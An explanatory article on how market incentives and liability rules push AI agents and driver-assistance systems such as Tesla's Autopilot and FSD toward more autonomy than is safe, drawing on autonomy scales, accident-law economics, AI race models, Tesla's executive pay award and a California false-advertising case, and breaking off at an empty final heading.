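# How market incentives push AI products toward more autonomy than is safe, and what could limit it

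## What does it mean for an AI product to be more autonomous than is safe?

The autonomy of an AI product is how much it does without a person checking or deciding. Cruise control has a little autonomy, since it holds a car's speed and leaves the rest to the driver. A driverless taxi has a lot. An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task for a user by taking many steps on a computer or online, and it also has a lot of autonomy if the user asks it to book a trip and then leaves it to work alone. Designers decide how much a product will do unasked, and users often adjust that setting.

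Saving effort is much of what customers pay for, so a company may gain by giving its product more autonomy than is safe. Without a way to measure autonomy and a definition of "too much", it is hard to judge whether companies do this. The car industry has had a scale for autonomy since 2014, and researchers have more recently proposed one for AI agents.

### The six levels of driving automation

The car scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of a voluntary standard from a worldwide association of engineers. It splits driving into separate jobs and specifies who does each one.

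| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system signals | Set conditions |
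| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The "set conditions" are the system's operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and so on for which its maker designed it.

The important change comes between Level 2 and Level 3, when the job of watching the road moves from the driver to the car. A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake by itself for an hour, but the driver has to catch the hazards it cannot recognise. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive when the system signals. At Level 4 the person no longer has to be ready. In SAE International's example, a passenger is asleep when the freeway ends, and the car has to bring itself to a safe state without help. Level 3 and 4 systems must also prevent their own use outside the conditions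 they were designed for. The standard doesn't require this of Level 2 systems, so a driver may be able to switch one on where it works badly.

The manufacturer sets both a car's level and its operating domain. According to a footnote in the standard, revenue potential and risk management may influence the choice of domain, alongside the limits of the technology. The level describes the role the manufacturer expects each party to play, whatever they actually do, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. Nobody can therefore tell a car's level by riding in it. Two cars could behave identically for a hundred miles and still have different levels because one manufacturer expects the driver to watch and the other does not.

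This makes the scale useful for assigning duties but a poor predictor of danger. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use it. They found that the scale influences decisions about which car to buy but is less clear than its audience needs. They did not think it would be easy to write a clearly better one.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

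Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent can become more capable without becoming more autonomous. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as something developers can choose without changing the model or its environment. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has low autonomy, while a weak agent working unsupervised on a simple task may have high autonomy. They suggest that people confuse autonomy with ability partly because benchmarks mostly score agents on finishing tasks alone.

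An agent's permissions, meaning the tools, accounts and sums of money it can reach, are separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little with it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call efficacy, an agent's power to affect its environment. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. Efficacy depends partly on the agent's skill and partly on where it is deployed, so the same underlying model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

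Some usage data suggests that an agent's autonomy can change separately from its capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked without a person stepping in. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of work went from under 25 minutes to over 45. That rise was fairly smooth across several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. These extreme cases don't show how typical use changed, and people may just have been giving the agent bigger jobs, though doing so also raises its autonomy.

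### One invoice, five roles

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To see how the levels differ, suppose a clerk at a small firm has to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800, and has an agent that can read the firm's email, search its purchase orders and use its online bank account. The model, tools and access are the same at every level.

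At Level 1, the clerk is an operator who runs the job and asks the agent for help with small tasks, such as finding the matching purchase order. The agent may suggest a next step but doesn't take it until the clerk agrees. At Level 2, the clerk is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the work. The clerk might check the supplier's bank details and leave the paperwork to the agent, and can take over any part at any time.

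When the clerk is a consultant (Level 3), the agent takes the lead. It works through the invoice, finds that the total is $300 above the purchase order, and asks the clerk what to do about the difference. The clerk can answer, comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.

An approver (Level 4) hears from the agent less often than a consultant does. The agent settles the $300 question by itself and prepares the transfer. It contacts the clerk only when it can't continue alone, for example because it lacks a password or because the clerk specified beforehand that payments need a sign-off. The clerk then sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the agent's next action. The consultant had to think about the invoice to answer an open question, whereas the approver only has to allow or refuse what the agent has already decided.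 Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of this level.

As an observer (Level 5), the clerk can read a log of the agent's actions and shut the whole agent down, but cannot block this one payment.

These level numbers don't mean the same thing as they do for cars. A Level 4 agent still stops for a person's approval, while a Level 4 car needs no human driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE scale to agents more directly. Their "partial autonomy" matches its automotive counterpart in requiring the person to stay engaged and be ready to take control at any moment.

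Products already on sale range from Level 1 to Level 5 in autonomy. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat-based agents at Levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 to 5. Agents sold to businesses are at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs a workflow and at Levels 3 to 5 once it is running. So the level that matters for their safety is the one they reach after the sale, when the customer runs the workflow.

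### When autonomy is too high

A setting is more autonomous than is safe if choosing it over some less autonomous setting adds more expected harm than benefit. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up over everyone it might affect, including people who never chose the product. In symbols, with H for expected harm and B for benefit, setting *a* is too autonomous if some less autonomous setting *b* satisfies H(*a*) − H(*b*) > B(*a*) − B(*b*).

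Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and two are fraudulent, each for $5,000, so $10,000 is at stake. The benefit of autonomy is the time it saves the clerk.

| Setting | Share of fraud the clerk catches | Cost of clerk's time | Expected loss to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 90% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Approver who reads each prompt | 80% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Approver who clicks without reading | None | $100 | $10,000 |
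| Observer | None | $0 | $10,000 |

If the clerk reads the prompts, moving from consultant to approver is worthwhile because it saves $2,000 of time and adds $1,000 of expected loss. Going on to observer saves only another $1,000 and adds $8,000 of expected loss, so it isn't worthwhile. If the clerk gets bored and stops reading, the approver setting becomes unsafe even though the software hasn't changed. It now saves $2,900 compared with consultant but adds $9,000 of expected loss. Removing the prompts would add no further fraud, since they weren't stopping any, so observer would look safe if it were compared only with approver. Each setting therefore has to be compared with every less autonomous one. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an agent that can earn money online and needs only a simple approval to go ahead has similar risks to one that needs no approval.

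How much autonomy is safe depends on how well people supervise the product in practice, which has to be observed. A maker's statement that users must check everything doesn't show that they do.

In the invoice example, the firm that chose the agent bears every loss. On roads, a buyer's choice can also harm other people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford running hands-free partial automation hit stationary cars at highway speed. The crashes had several causes, including alcohol. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), three people died, all of them drivers of the cars that were struck. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. A buyer who weighs the convenience of such a system only against their own risk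 ignores the risk to people in other cars.

The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents". This covers the public at large, and the word "unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain. Neither the statute nor the definition above can settle how to weigh an hour of saved attention against a small chance of somebody's death. People will disagree about that, and the chance is often poorly known. In many real cases, the definition will identify what to compare but won't yield a number.

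More autonomy does not always mean more danger. Driverless shuttles have carried airport passengers for decades at Level 4, on tracks where barriers keep other traffic out. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem, despite its lower level. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues think the observer level may be justifiable in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complicated that human intervention would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are warier, arguing that more autonomy always reduces human oversight and that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's capabilities are limited and well aligned with what people want, and its effects are wholly contained. An agent that pays invoices from a live bank account would not meet these conditions, because its effects would not be contained.

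### The two American road-safety agencies

Much of the evidence about autonomy in cars comes from two federal bodies with very different powers. One, the NTSB, is an independent agency that investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It doesn't assign blame and can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

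The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. It uses the SAE levels in its rules, issues vehicle safety standards, and oversees recalls, which require manufacturers to fix safety defects in vehicles they have already sold. According to *Vehicle Recalls*, NHTSA's guide for owners, an "unreasonable safety risk" or a failure to meet minimum standards triggers a recall, and the owner pays nothing for the repair. Under the U.S. Code, if the government makes a final decision that a defect exists after hearing the manufacturer's case, the Secretary of Transportation "shall order" the company to notify owners and fix it. Such orders are seldom needed. NHTSA notes that manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, and others follow pressure from its investigations.

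## Why would a company sell more autonomy than is safe?

A company can charge customers for the effort that autonomy saves them, but it usually pays for only part of the harm that autonomy causes. The rest falls on its customers and on people who never bought the product. If the company's share is small enough, its most profitable product will be more autonomous than is safe, even if the company estimates the harm correctly. Competition and the stock market can add to the pressure to sell that product.

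### The seller's share of harm

Suppose a carmaker can sell the same car with any of three settings. In the assisted setting, the car helps with steering while the driver does most of the driving. In the supervised setting, the car drives itself while the driver watches. In the unsupervised setting, the driver can do something else. The figures are invented and are in dollars per buyer per year.

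| Setting | Value to buyer | Expected harm | Gain to society | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 200 | 50 | 150 | 190 |
| Supervised | 600 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Unsupervised | 1,500 | 1,800 | −300 | 1,140 |

The assisted version is best for society. Compared with it, the supervised version adds $400 of value but $450 of harm, so it is already too autonomous. The unsupervised version is worse for society than selling nothing.

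The profit column depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the seller pays for 10% of it through legal claims, buyers bear 40%, and third parties, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, bear 50%. Buyers will pay less for a car that they expect to hurt them, but they notice only a quarter of the harm they bear, so the price falls by only 10% of the total harm. The seller's share of harm, f, is the fraction of expected harm that reaches the seller through legal claims or a lower price, which here is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Ignoring production costs, and assuming the seller can charge everything a setting seems to be worth, it earns V − fH, where V is the value to the buyer and H is the expected harm. The unsupervised setting earns the most, so the seller chooses it.

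If buyers learn the true risk, they take the whole 40% into account and f rises to 0.5. The seller's profits become $175 for assisted, $350 for supervised and $600 for unsupervised. It still chooses unsupervised, because the harm to third parties costs it nothing. Supervised becomes the most profitable setting only when f passes about 0.69, and assisted only when f passes about 0.89. A reform that raised f from 0.2 to 0.6 would cost this seller $720 a year per buyer without changing its choice.

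The seller also tolerates more harm than is best for society before switching to supervised driving. At f = 0.2, the harm from unsupervised driving would have to exceed $5,000 before supervised driving became more profitable, but unsupervised driving stops being the best setting for society at $1,350. Better engineering could bring the harm below $1,350, and then selling unsupervised cars would be the right choice. This seller would sell them either way, so a company's decision to sell a very autonomous product is weak evidence about whether the product is safe.

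### Harm to people outside the sale

Economists have studied this kind of gap for decades in the law of accidents. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares negligence, under which people who cause an accident pay damages only if they failed to take due care, with strict liability, under which they pay regardless. In Shavell's model, when the victims are strangers, both rules make people careful, but only strict liability also makes them limit how much of the dangerous activity they do.

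Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers who all take due care but still injure some pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, the drivers owe nothing for those injuries, so competition holds fares down to the cost of running a cab. Passengers take too many rides because the fare leaves out the pedestrians' losses. Under strict liability, the drivers have to raise fares by the expected cost of the injuries, so people ride less.

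The number of miles a car drives itself is a lot like the number of taxi rides. A court can examine whether a carmaker tested its software properly or fitted an adequate alarm, but will find it harder to say that customers should have used the system on half as many roads. Negligence law also has trouble with carelessness that is difficult to prove. The example in Shavell (2018) is texting while driving, which people may do under a negligence rule because they expect that nobody will be able to prove it.

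Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that harm from AI systems is likely to affect third parties, and that some of it may be too large for any company or insurer to cover. They add that other harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, may be too diffuse to trace to a single company.

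### Buyers who underestimate the risk

Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) shows that when buyers misjudge how reliable a product is, the market generally fails, and that this failure can be hard to correct. The model assumes that buyers' beliefs about a product depend only on its actual reliability, a simplification Spence acknowledged as a weakness. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) lists the paper among the early formal models in this field.

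Real sellers can also influence buyers' beliefs directly, through a product's name or its advertising, and the worked example suggests why they might prefer this to improving safety. If the seller of the unsupervised setting spends money on safety and cuts the harm by a tenth, or $180, its profit at f = 0.2 rises by only $36. If it instead persuades buyers to ignore the risk entirely, f falls to 0.1 and its profit rises by $180, five times as much. Judging whether any carmaker has acted on this incentive requires looking at how companies marketed driver assistance and what buyers came to believe about it.

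Mistaken beliefs also weaken a common argument for limiting liability. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* attributes to Polinsky and Shavell the view that the law should make a firm pay only for harm to third parties, because buyers' own expected losses already reduce the price they will pay. In the worked example, if buyers are well informed, making the seller pay for all third-party harm brings f to 1, and it sells the assisted product. If buyers still notice only a quarter of their own risk, f reaches just 0.7, and the seller chooses supervised, which earns it $250 against $240 for unsupervised. The same survey includes Goldberg and Zipursky's reply that buyers and third parties can be hard to tell apart. They ask which of the two a smoker's family would be. A passenger in a car is similarly hard to classify.

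In Shavell's model, strict liability towards buyers solves the problem of buyers misjudging risk. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to estimate the risk, and the price already includes it. But Shavell notes that this works only for losses that money can compensate for. A driver who underestimates the chance of being killed will still take more risk than they would if they judged it correctly, however much the company owes afterwards.

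A seller with little competition tends to charge a high price and sell too little. Buyers who underestimate the product's risk partly offset this by buying more, so their mistake doesn't always lead them to buy too much. Polinsky and Rogerson, in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (1983), found that negligence can work better than strict liability for this reason if the seller has enough market power. Their result is about how many units a company sells. It doesn't justify selling a more dangerous setting, because both rules in their model give companies the right incentive to make each unit safe.

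### A driver to take the blame

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) has a footnote about Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's partial automation system for most kinds of road: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". The footnote is accurate, but it also lets the company argue after a crash that the driver should have been watching. A court may reject that argument or divide the blame, but when the argument succeeds, it lowers f.

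Suppose removing the driver leaves nobody else to blame, so the seller has to pay for all third-party harm from the unsupervised setting. For that setting alone, f rises to 0.7 and profit drops from $1,140 to $240. The supervised setting still has an f of 0.2 and earns $500, so it becomes the seller's best choice.

The seller could earn even more if customers used the supervised setting as though it were unsupervised. They would get most of the $1,500 of convenience and cause most of the $1,800 of harm, while the seller still instructed them in the manual to watch the road. Profit would approach the original $1,140. These drivers would be like the clerk who approves every payment without reading the prompt. The seller therefore has a reason to officially require a human supervisor, but little reason to make sure the supervisor is paying attention.

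### Losing customers to a less cautious rival

Competition doesn't fix this if buyers and sellers ignore the same harms. Suppose several carmakers compete until each charges only enough to cover its legal costs. Buyers keep the gains, but they rank the settings as the single seller did. After subtracting the price and the risk they notice, they value the unsupervised setting at $1,140 a year and the assisted one at $190. A company that sold only assisted cars would have to make up the $950 difference by cutting its price, but its price would be only $5, so it would in effect have to pay people to drive its cars.

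Companies may also gain from getting to market first. Askell and colleagues describe how this could produce a race to the bottom. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind, and they cut theirs to catch up. The companies may end up in much the same order as before, with more dangerous products. A price war also leaves every firm worse off, but it benefits customers, whereas a race to cut safety hurts them and third parties.

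*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical version. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

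If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams have no reason to change *s* when these effects balance, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is total safety.

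Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ at 1.5 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

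In this model, more teams and greater enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about the teams' capabilities does too. When all the capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the second team is close behind. The danger always falls as μ, the importance of skill, rises, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions.

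The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas carmakers sell cars every year and several can do well at once. It also doesn't include autonomy, although releasing a more autonomous product before testing it fully is a similar gamble. Unlike the worked example, the model has no third parties whose losses the teams could ignore. A disaster wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain, but the teams still take the risk because a rival might win. A large enough prize for being first could therefore push companies towards unsafe products even if f were 1.

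The size of that prize is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. They acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from getting to market early, don't seem to race to the bottom. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces already make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

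### Tesla's award to its chief executive

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make. If they believe it will soon sell driverless cars, its share price can rise before it has sold any, and executives who own shares gain. Most companies leave this incentive implicit, but Tesla has written part of it into a contract.

On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to about 424 million shares to Elon Musk, its chief executive, with about 77% of the vote, excluding abstentions. According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), which contains the agreement, the shares come in twelve equal parts. To earn the first, Musk must bring the company's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational milestones. The last requires a market value of $8.5 trillion and all twelve milestones. None of the milestones measures safety. Eight are profit targets, and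 the other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 1 million robots delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation.

Tesla can meet the award's subscription milestone by selling partial automation to more people, without making it any more autonomous. This is because the award defines "FSD" as any advanced driving system, whatever its marketing name, that can "provide autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". The target is a daily average of at least 10 million subscriptions over three consecutive months, counting one-off purchases but not free trials. To meet the robotaxi milestone, Tesla must remove the driver, because a robotaxi has to use FSD to carry passengers "without a human driver in the vehicle". That target is also a daily average over three months.

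Musk could earn ten of the twelve parts without reaching either target, although the eleventh requires at least one and the twelfth requires both. The alternatives are demanding, since the lowest profit target is $50 billion over four quarters and Tesla earned about $15 billion on the same measure in the year to June 2026. The agreement also has an exception for events outside the company's control, including laws that restrict FSD or robotaxis. If such an event substantially hinders one of the newer product goals, Musk can earn shares on market value alone from September 2028. This should make his pay somewhat less dependent on defeating regulation, though its value still depends on how investors expect regulation to affect the company.

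Tesla now reports its subscriptions to investors using the award's definition. The count rose from 0.95 million in mid-2025 to 1.48 million a year later. It had reached 1.74 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Tesla will reach 10 million in roughly eight years if it keeps adding about 260,000 a quarter, or in three to four years if it sustains the past year's growth of 67%. Either would be before the award ends in September 2035.

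The sales are valuable in themselves. Stumpf calculates that about half of these customers pay $99 a month, which comes to around $1.04 billion a year, and three-quarters of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with FSD. Su (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, for Tencent News, that Tesla gave growing FSD revenue as one reason its profit margin on cars improved. Tesla has much further to go with robotaxis. Su puts their total driverless distance at nearly 3.2 million kilometres by the end of September 2026, about three kilometres for each of the million vehicles in the target.

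All this is good evidence that Tesla and its chief executive gain from selling more autonomy, but it doesn't show that the award caused any particular design choice. Tesla had sold driver assistance for years before its board granted the award in September 2025, so the award can't explain how those earlier systems worked. The board may have picked these milestones because the company was already pursuing them. People at Tesla may also sincerely believe that automation will save lives, which would lead them to many of the same decisions.

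An internal message rejecting stricter driver monitoring because it would reduce subscriptions would be strong evidence that the incentive changed a product. It would also be strong evidence if a company loosened its alerts soon after its pay terms changed, and rivals with different pay terms did not. Without such evidence, the existence of an incentive makes one explanation of a design more plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

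### When caution pays

Companies also lose money by selling dangerous products. Askell and colleagues give the usual economic argument: if customers know how safe each product is, they will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them, and accidents bring lawsuits, damaged reputations and possibly new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore want to be careful. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking to study a worst case, but they say that people who work at AI companies care about more than profit, and that their other motives will rarely favour recklessness. They also warn that assuming companies seek only profit could help make it true.

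In the worked example, the seller would switch to supervised driving only if f rose by about 0.49, which means a damaged reputation would have to cost it another 49 cents for every dollar of expected harm. This could happen, since the business lost after an accident needn't be proportional to the injury. The driverless taxi company Cruise, for example, never recovered from its handling of a single crash in 2023. The penalty can even be too large. If unsupervised driving caused only $1,300 of harm, it would be the best setting for society, but a seller whose f was above 1.04 would offer assisted driving instead.

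Reputation works only if customers can tell which company is safer. Shavell gives the example of restaurants that aren't liable for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they will avoid the dirty ones, so every restaurant has a reason to be clean. If they know the average risk exactly but can't tell restaurants apart, a restaurant that pays for better hygiene can't charge more for its meals. It loses out to cheaper competitors, so restaurants stay dirty.

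Car owners often can't tell from their own experience whether a driving system is safe. Serious crashes are rare for any one driver, so a moderately unsafe system will still give most owners years of uneventful trips. They will learn more from published crash rates, provided someone collects comparable figures. When a crash does happen, the company's reputation suffers less if people blame the driver. Pedestrians can't switch to a competitor, because they aren't the company's customers.

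Caution should therefore be most profitable where the buyer bears most of the harm, can see its cause and will buy again. The firm that uses an agent to pay its invoices fits this description fairly well, since it loses its own money and can check the agent's log. A driverless taxi company also has a strong reason to be cautious, because it runs the cars itself. It has no driver to blame for a crash, and news reports show its name on the vehicle. A carmaker selling supervised automation has less reason, because it can blame the driver and the people its customers hit are mostly not its own customers.

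## How was driver assistance marketed, and what did buyers believe?

Tesla has the longest and most disputed record of product names, advertising and safety claims of any carmaker that could gain from buyers underestimating the risk.

### Tesla's names and promises

Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 for a system that steered within a lane and kept its distance from the car ahead. The driver had to watch the road the whole time. Tesla called the steering a "hands-on feature" in its manual, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

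In October 2016 Tesla began selling a further package called Full Self-Driving Capability. Buyers paid largely for software that Tesla had yet to release. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) records that Elon Musk told a press conference in October 2016 that every new Tesla had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy", meaning it could drive itself anywhere once the software was ready. He also said he expected to demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls by the end of 2017. In 2025 Tesla did not dispute that its cars still couldn't do this.

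The hardware claim stayed on Tesla's website until August 2024. That year, Musk told investors that the company would have to replace the computers in some cars whose owners had bought the package, and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought" it.

| Period | Tesla's name or claim | What the driver had to do |
|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | Autopilot | Keep hands on the wheel and watch the road |
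| From 2016 | Full Self-Driving Capability | Watch the road and be ready to take over |
| From May 2021 | Trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | The same |
| After November 2023 | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The same |
| October 2026, in Europe | Tesla Assisted Driving | The same |

A false promise about next year's software costs the buyer money but doesn't necessarily make anyone drive less carefully today. The "no action required" wording was more dangerous because readers could think it described the car already on sale. Tesla is now more careful, telling customers on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the system can drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision but doesn't replace them as the driver.

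### What other carmakers called theirs

Several rivals chose names that suggest help for the driver. BMW sold Driving Assistant Plus, Audi and Acura had Traffic Jam Assist, and Nissan had ProPILOT Assist. General Motors (GM) chose Super Cruise and Ford chose BlueCruise, which both sound like versions of cruise control.

Some systems with modest names gave drivers more freedom than Tesla's did. GM and Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, as IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains, while the Nissan and Tesla systems in the same study required hands on the wheel. GM made this freedom its selling point, with television commercials that showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Those commercials accurately showed what GM's system allowed, while the name of Tesla's system hinted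 at hands-free driving, which its manual ruled out.

### What people believed

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) tested the system names without mentioning the brands or describing what the systems did. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers and asked each about two of five names, chosen at random. Of the people who heard "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

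About 800 people answered questions about each name, and the names were assigned at random, so the name almost certainly caused the difference. Why it did is less clear. Autopilot was already famous, and some people may have been remembering news about Tesla rather than reacting to the word. The question about taking hands off the wheel also had a different right answer for Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving.

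Owners have seen the warnings and used the system, so they know more about it than its name. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a phone and online survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The table combines its results with the descriptions of marketing in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

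| System | Hands on the wheel | Name or advertising | Users comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | Not required in set conditions | Commercials with clapping drivers | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Required | Name borrowed from aircraft | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Required | "Assist" in the name | 12% |

Tesla's system had the most misleading name but came second to GM's. The samples are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap between GM and Tesla, but not the gap between either company and Nissan. GM's result suggests that a company can encourage over-reliance without a misleading name, if the product and its commercials make people feel they can relax.

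These owners chose their cars, though, and people who like handing over control may seek out cars that allow it. Most of the Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of the Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly men. Mueller and colleagues think the design of the systems contributed to the differences, but they caution that the results may not generalise.

Neither study measured crashes. Drivers who feel comfortable treating a car as self-driving may still watch the road, and those who look away usually won't crash. Suppose 53% of one system's drivers look away and it makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, while only 12% look away from another system that makes one every 10,000 miles. The second system will make more than twice as many unwatched mistakes per mile. To connect beliefs with deaths, researchers need crash rates on comparable roads, or investigations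 of individual crashes, such as those in which NHTSA found that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do.

### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can punish misleading advertising by stopping a company from selling cars. It began investigating Tesla in 2021, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. In November 2023 it filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences. The DMV argued that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and the "no action required" sentence, advertised Tesla's cars as able to drive themselves when they could not.

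Tesla replied that the California DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, and had waited too long to act. It also claimed a free-speech right to use the names, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported. After the DMV filed its accusations, Tesla changed the second name to Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

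An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. Electrek quotes the judge as saying that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It dropped the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla failed to address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

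Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences. Electrek called this a settlement, but the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), dated February 17, describes only "corrective action". By then, Tesla was trying to have the ruling overturned. In a complaint dated February 13, it said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

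Nearly five years passed between the advertising at issue and the DMV's final announcement, and the order didn't stop Tesla's sales for even a day. A company that expected the same treatment would have little financial reason to choose a more modest name at the start.

### Autopilot disappears

In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, although the DMV had objected to its name and Tesla could have renamed it. On February 14, the DMV's deadline, Tesla also stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000, leaving only the $99 monthly subscription. New customers who wanted a car that steered itself now had to subscribe to FSD, which is more autonomous and also handles junctions and city streets. Electrek argues that Tesla used the DMV's order to push owners towards FSD.

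The sales figures fit that explanation. Tesla gained about 150,000 FSD customers between mid-2025 and early 2026, and about 380,000 from then to mid-2026. But Tesla was also updating the software, and some people may have hurried to buy FSD outright before that option ended.

The order probably prompted Tesla to do something it already wanted to do. Subscriptions bring in steady revenue, and they count towards a target in Musk's pay award. Even so, a regulator that regulates product names without considering what else is on sale may leave buyers with fewer cautious products. Whether this made anyone less safe depends on how FSD's crash record compares with Autopilot's, and on how many buyers settled for ordinary cruise control instead.

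### Buyers who sued

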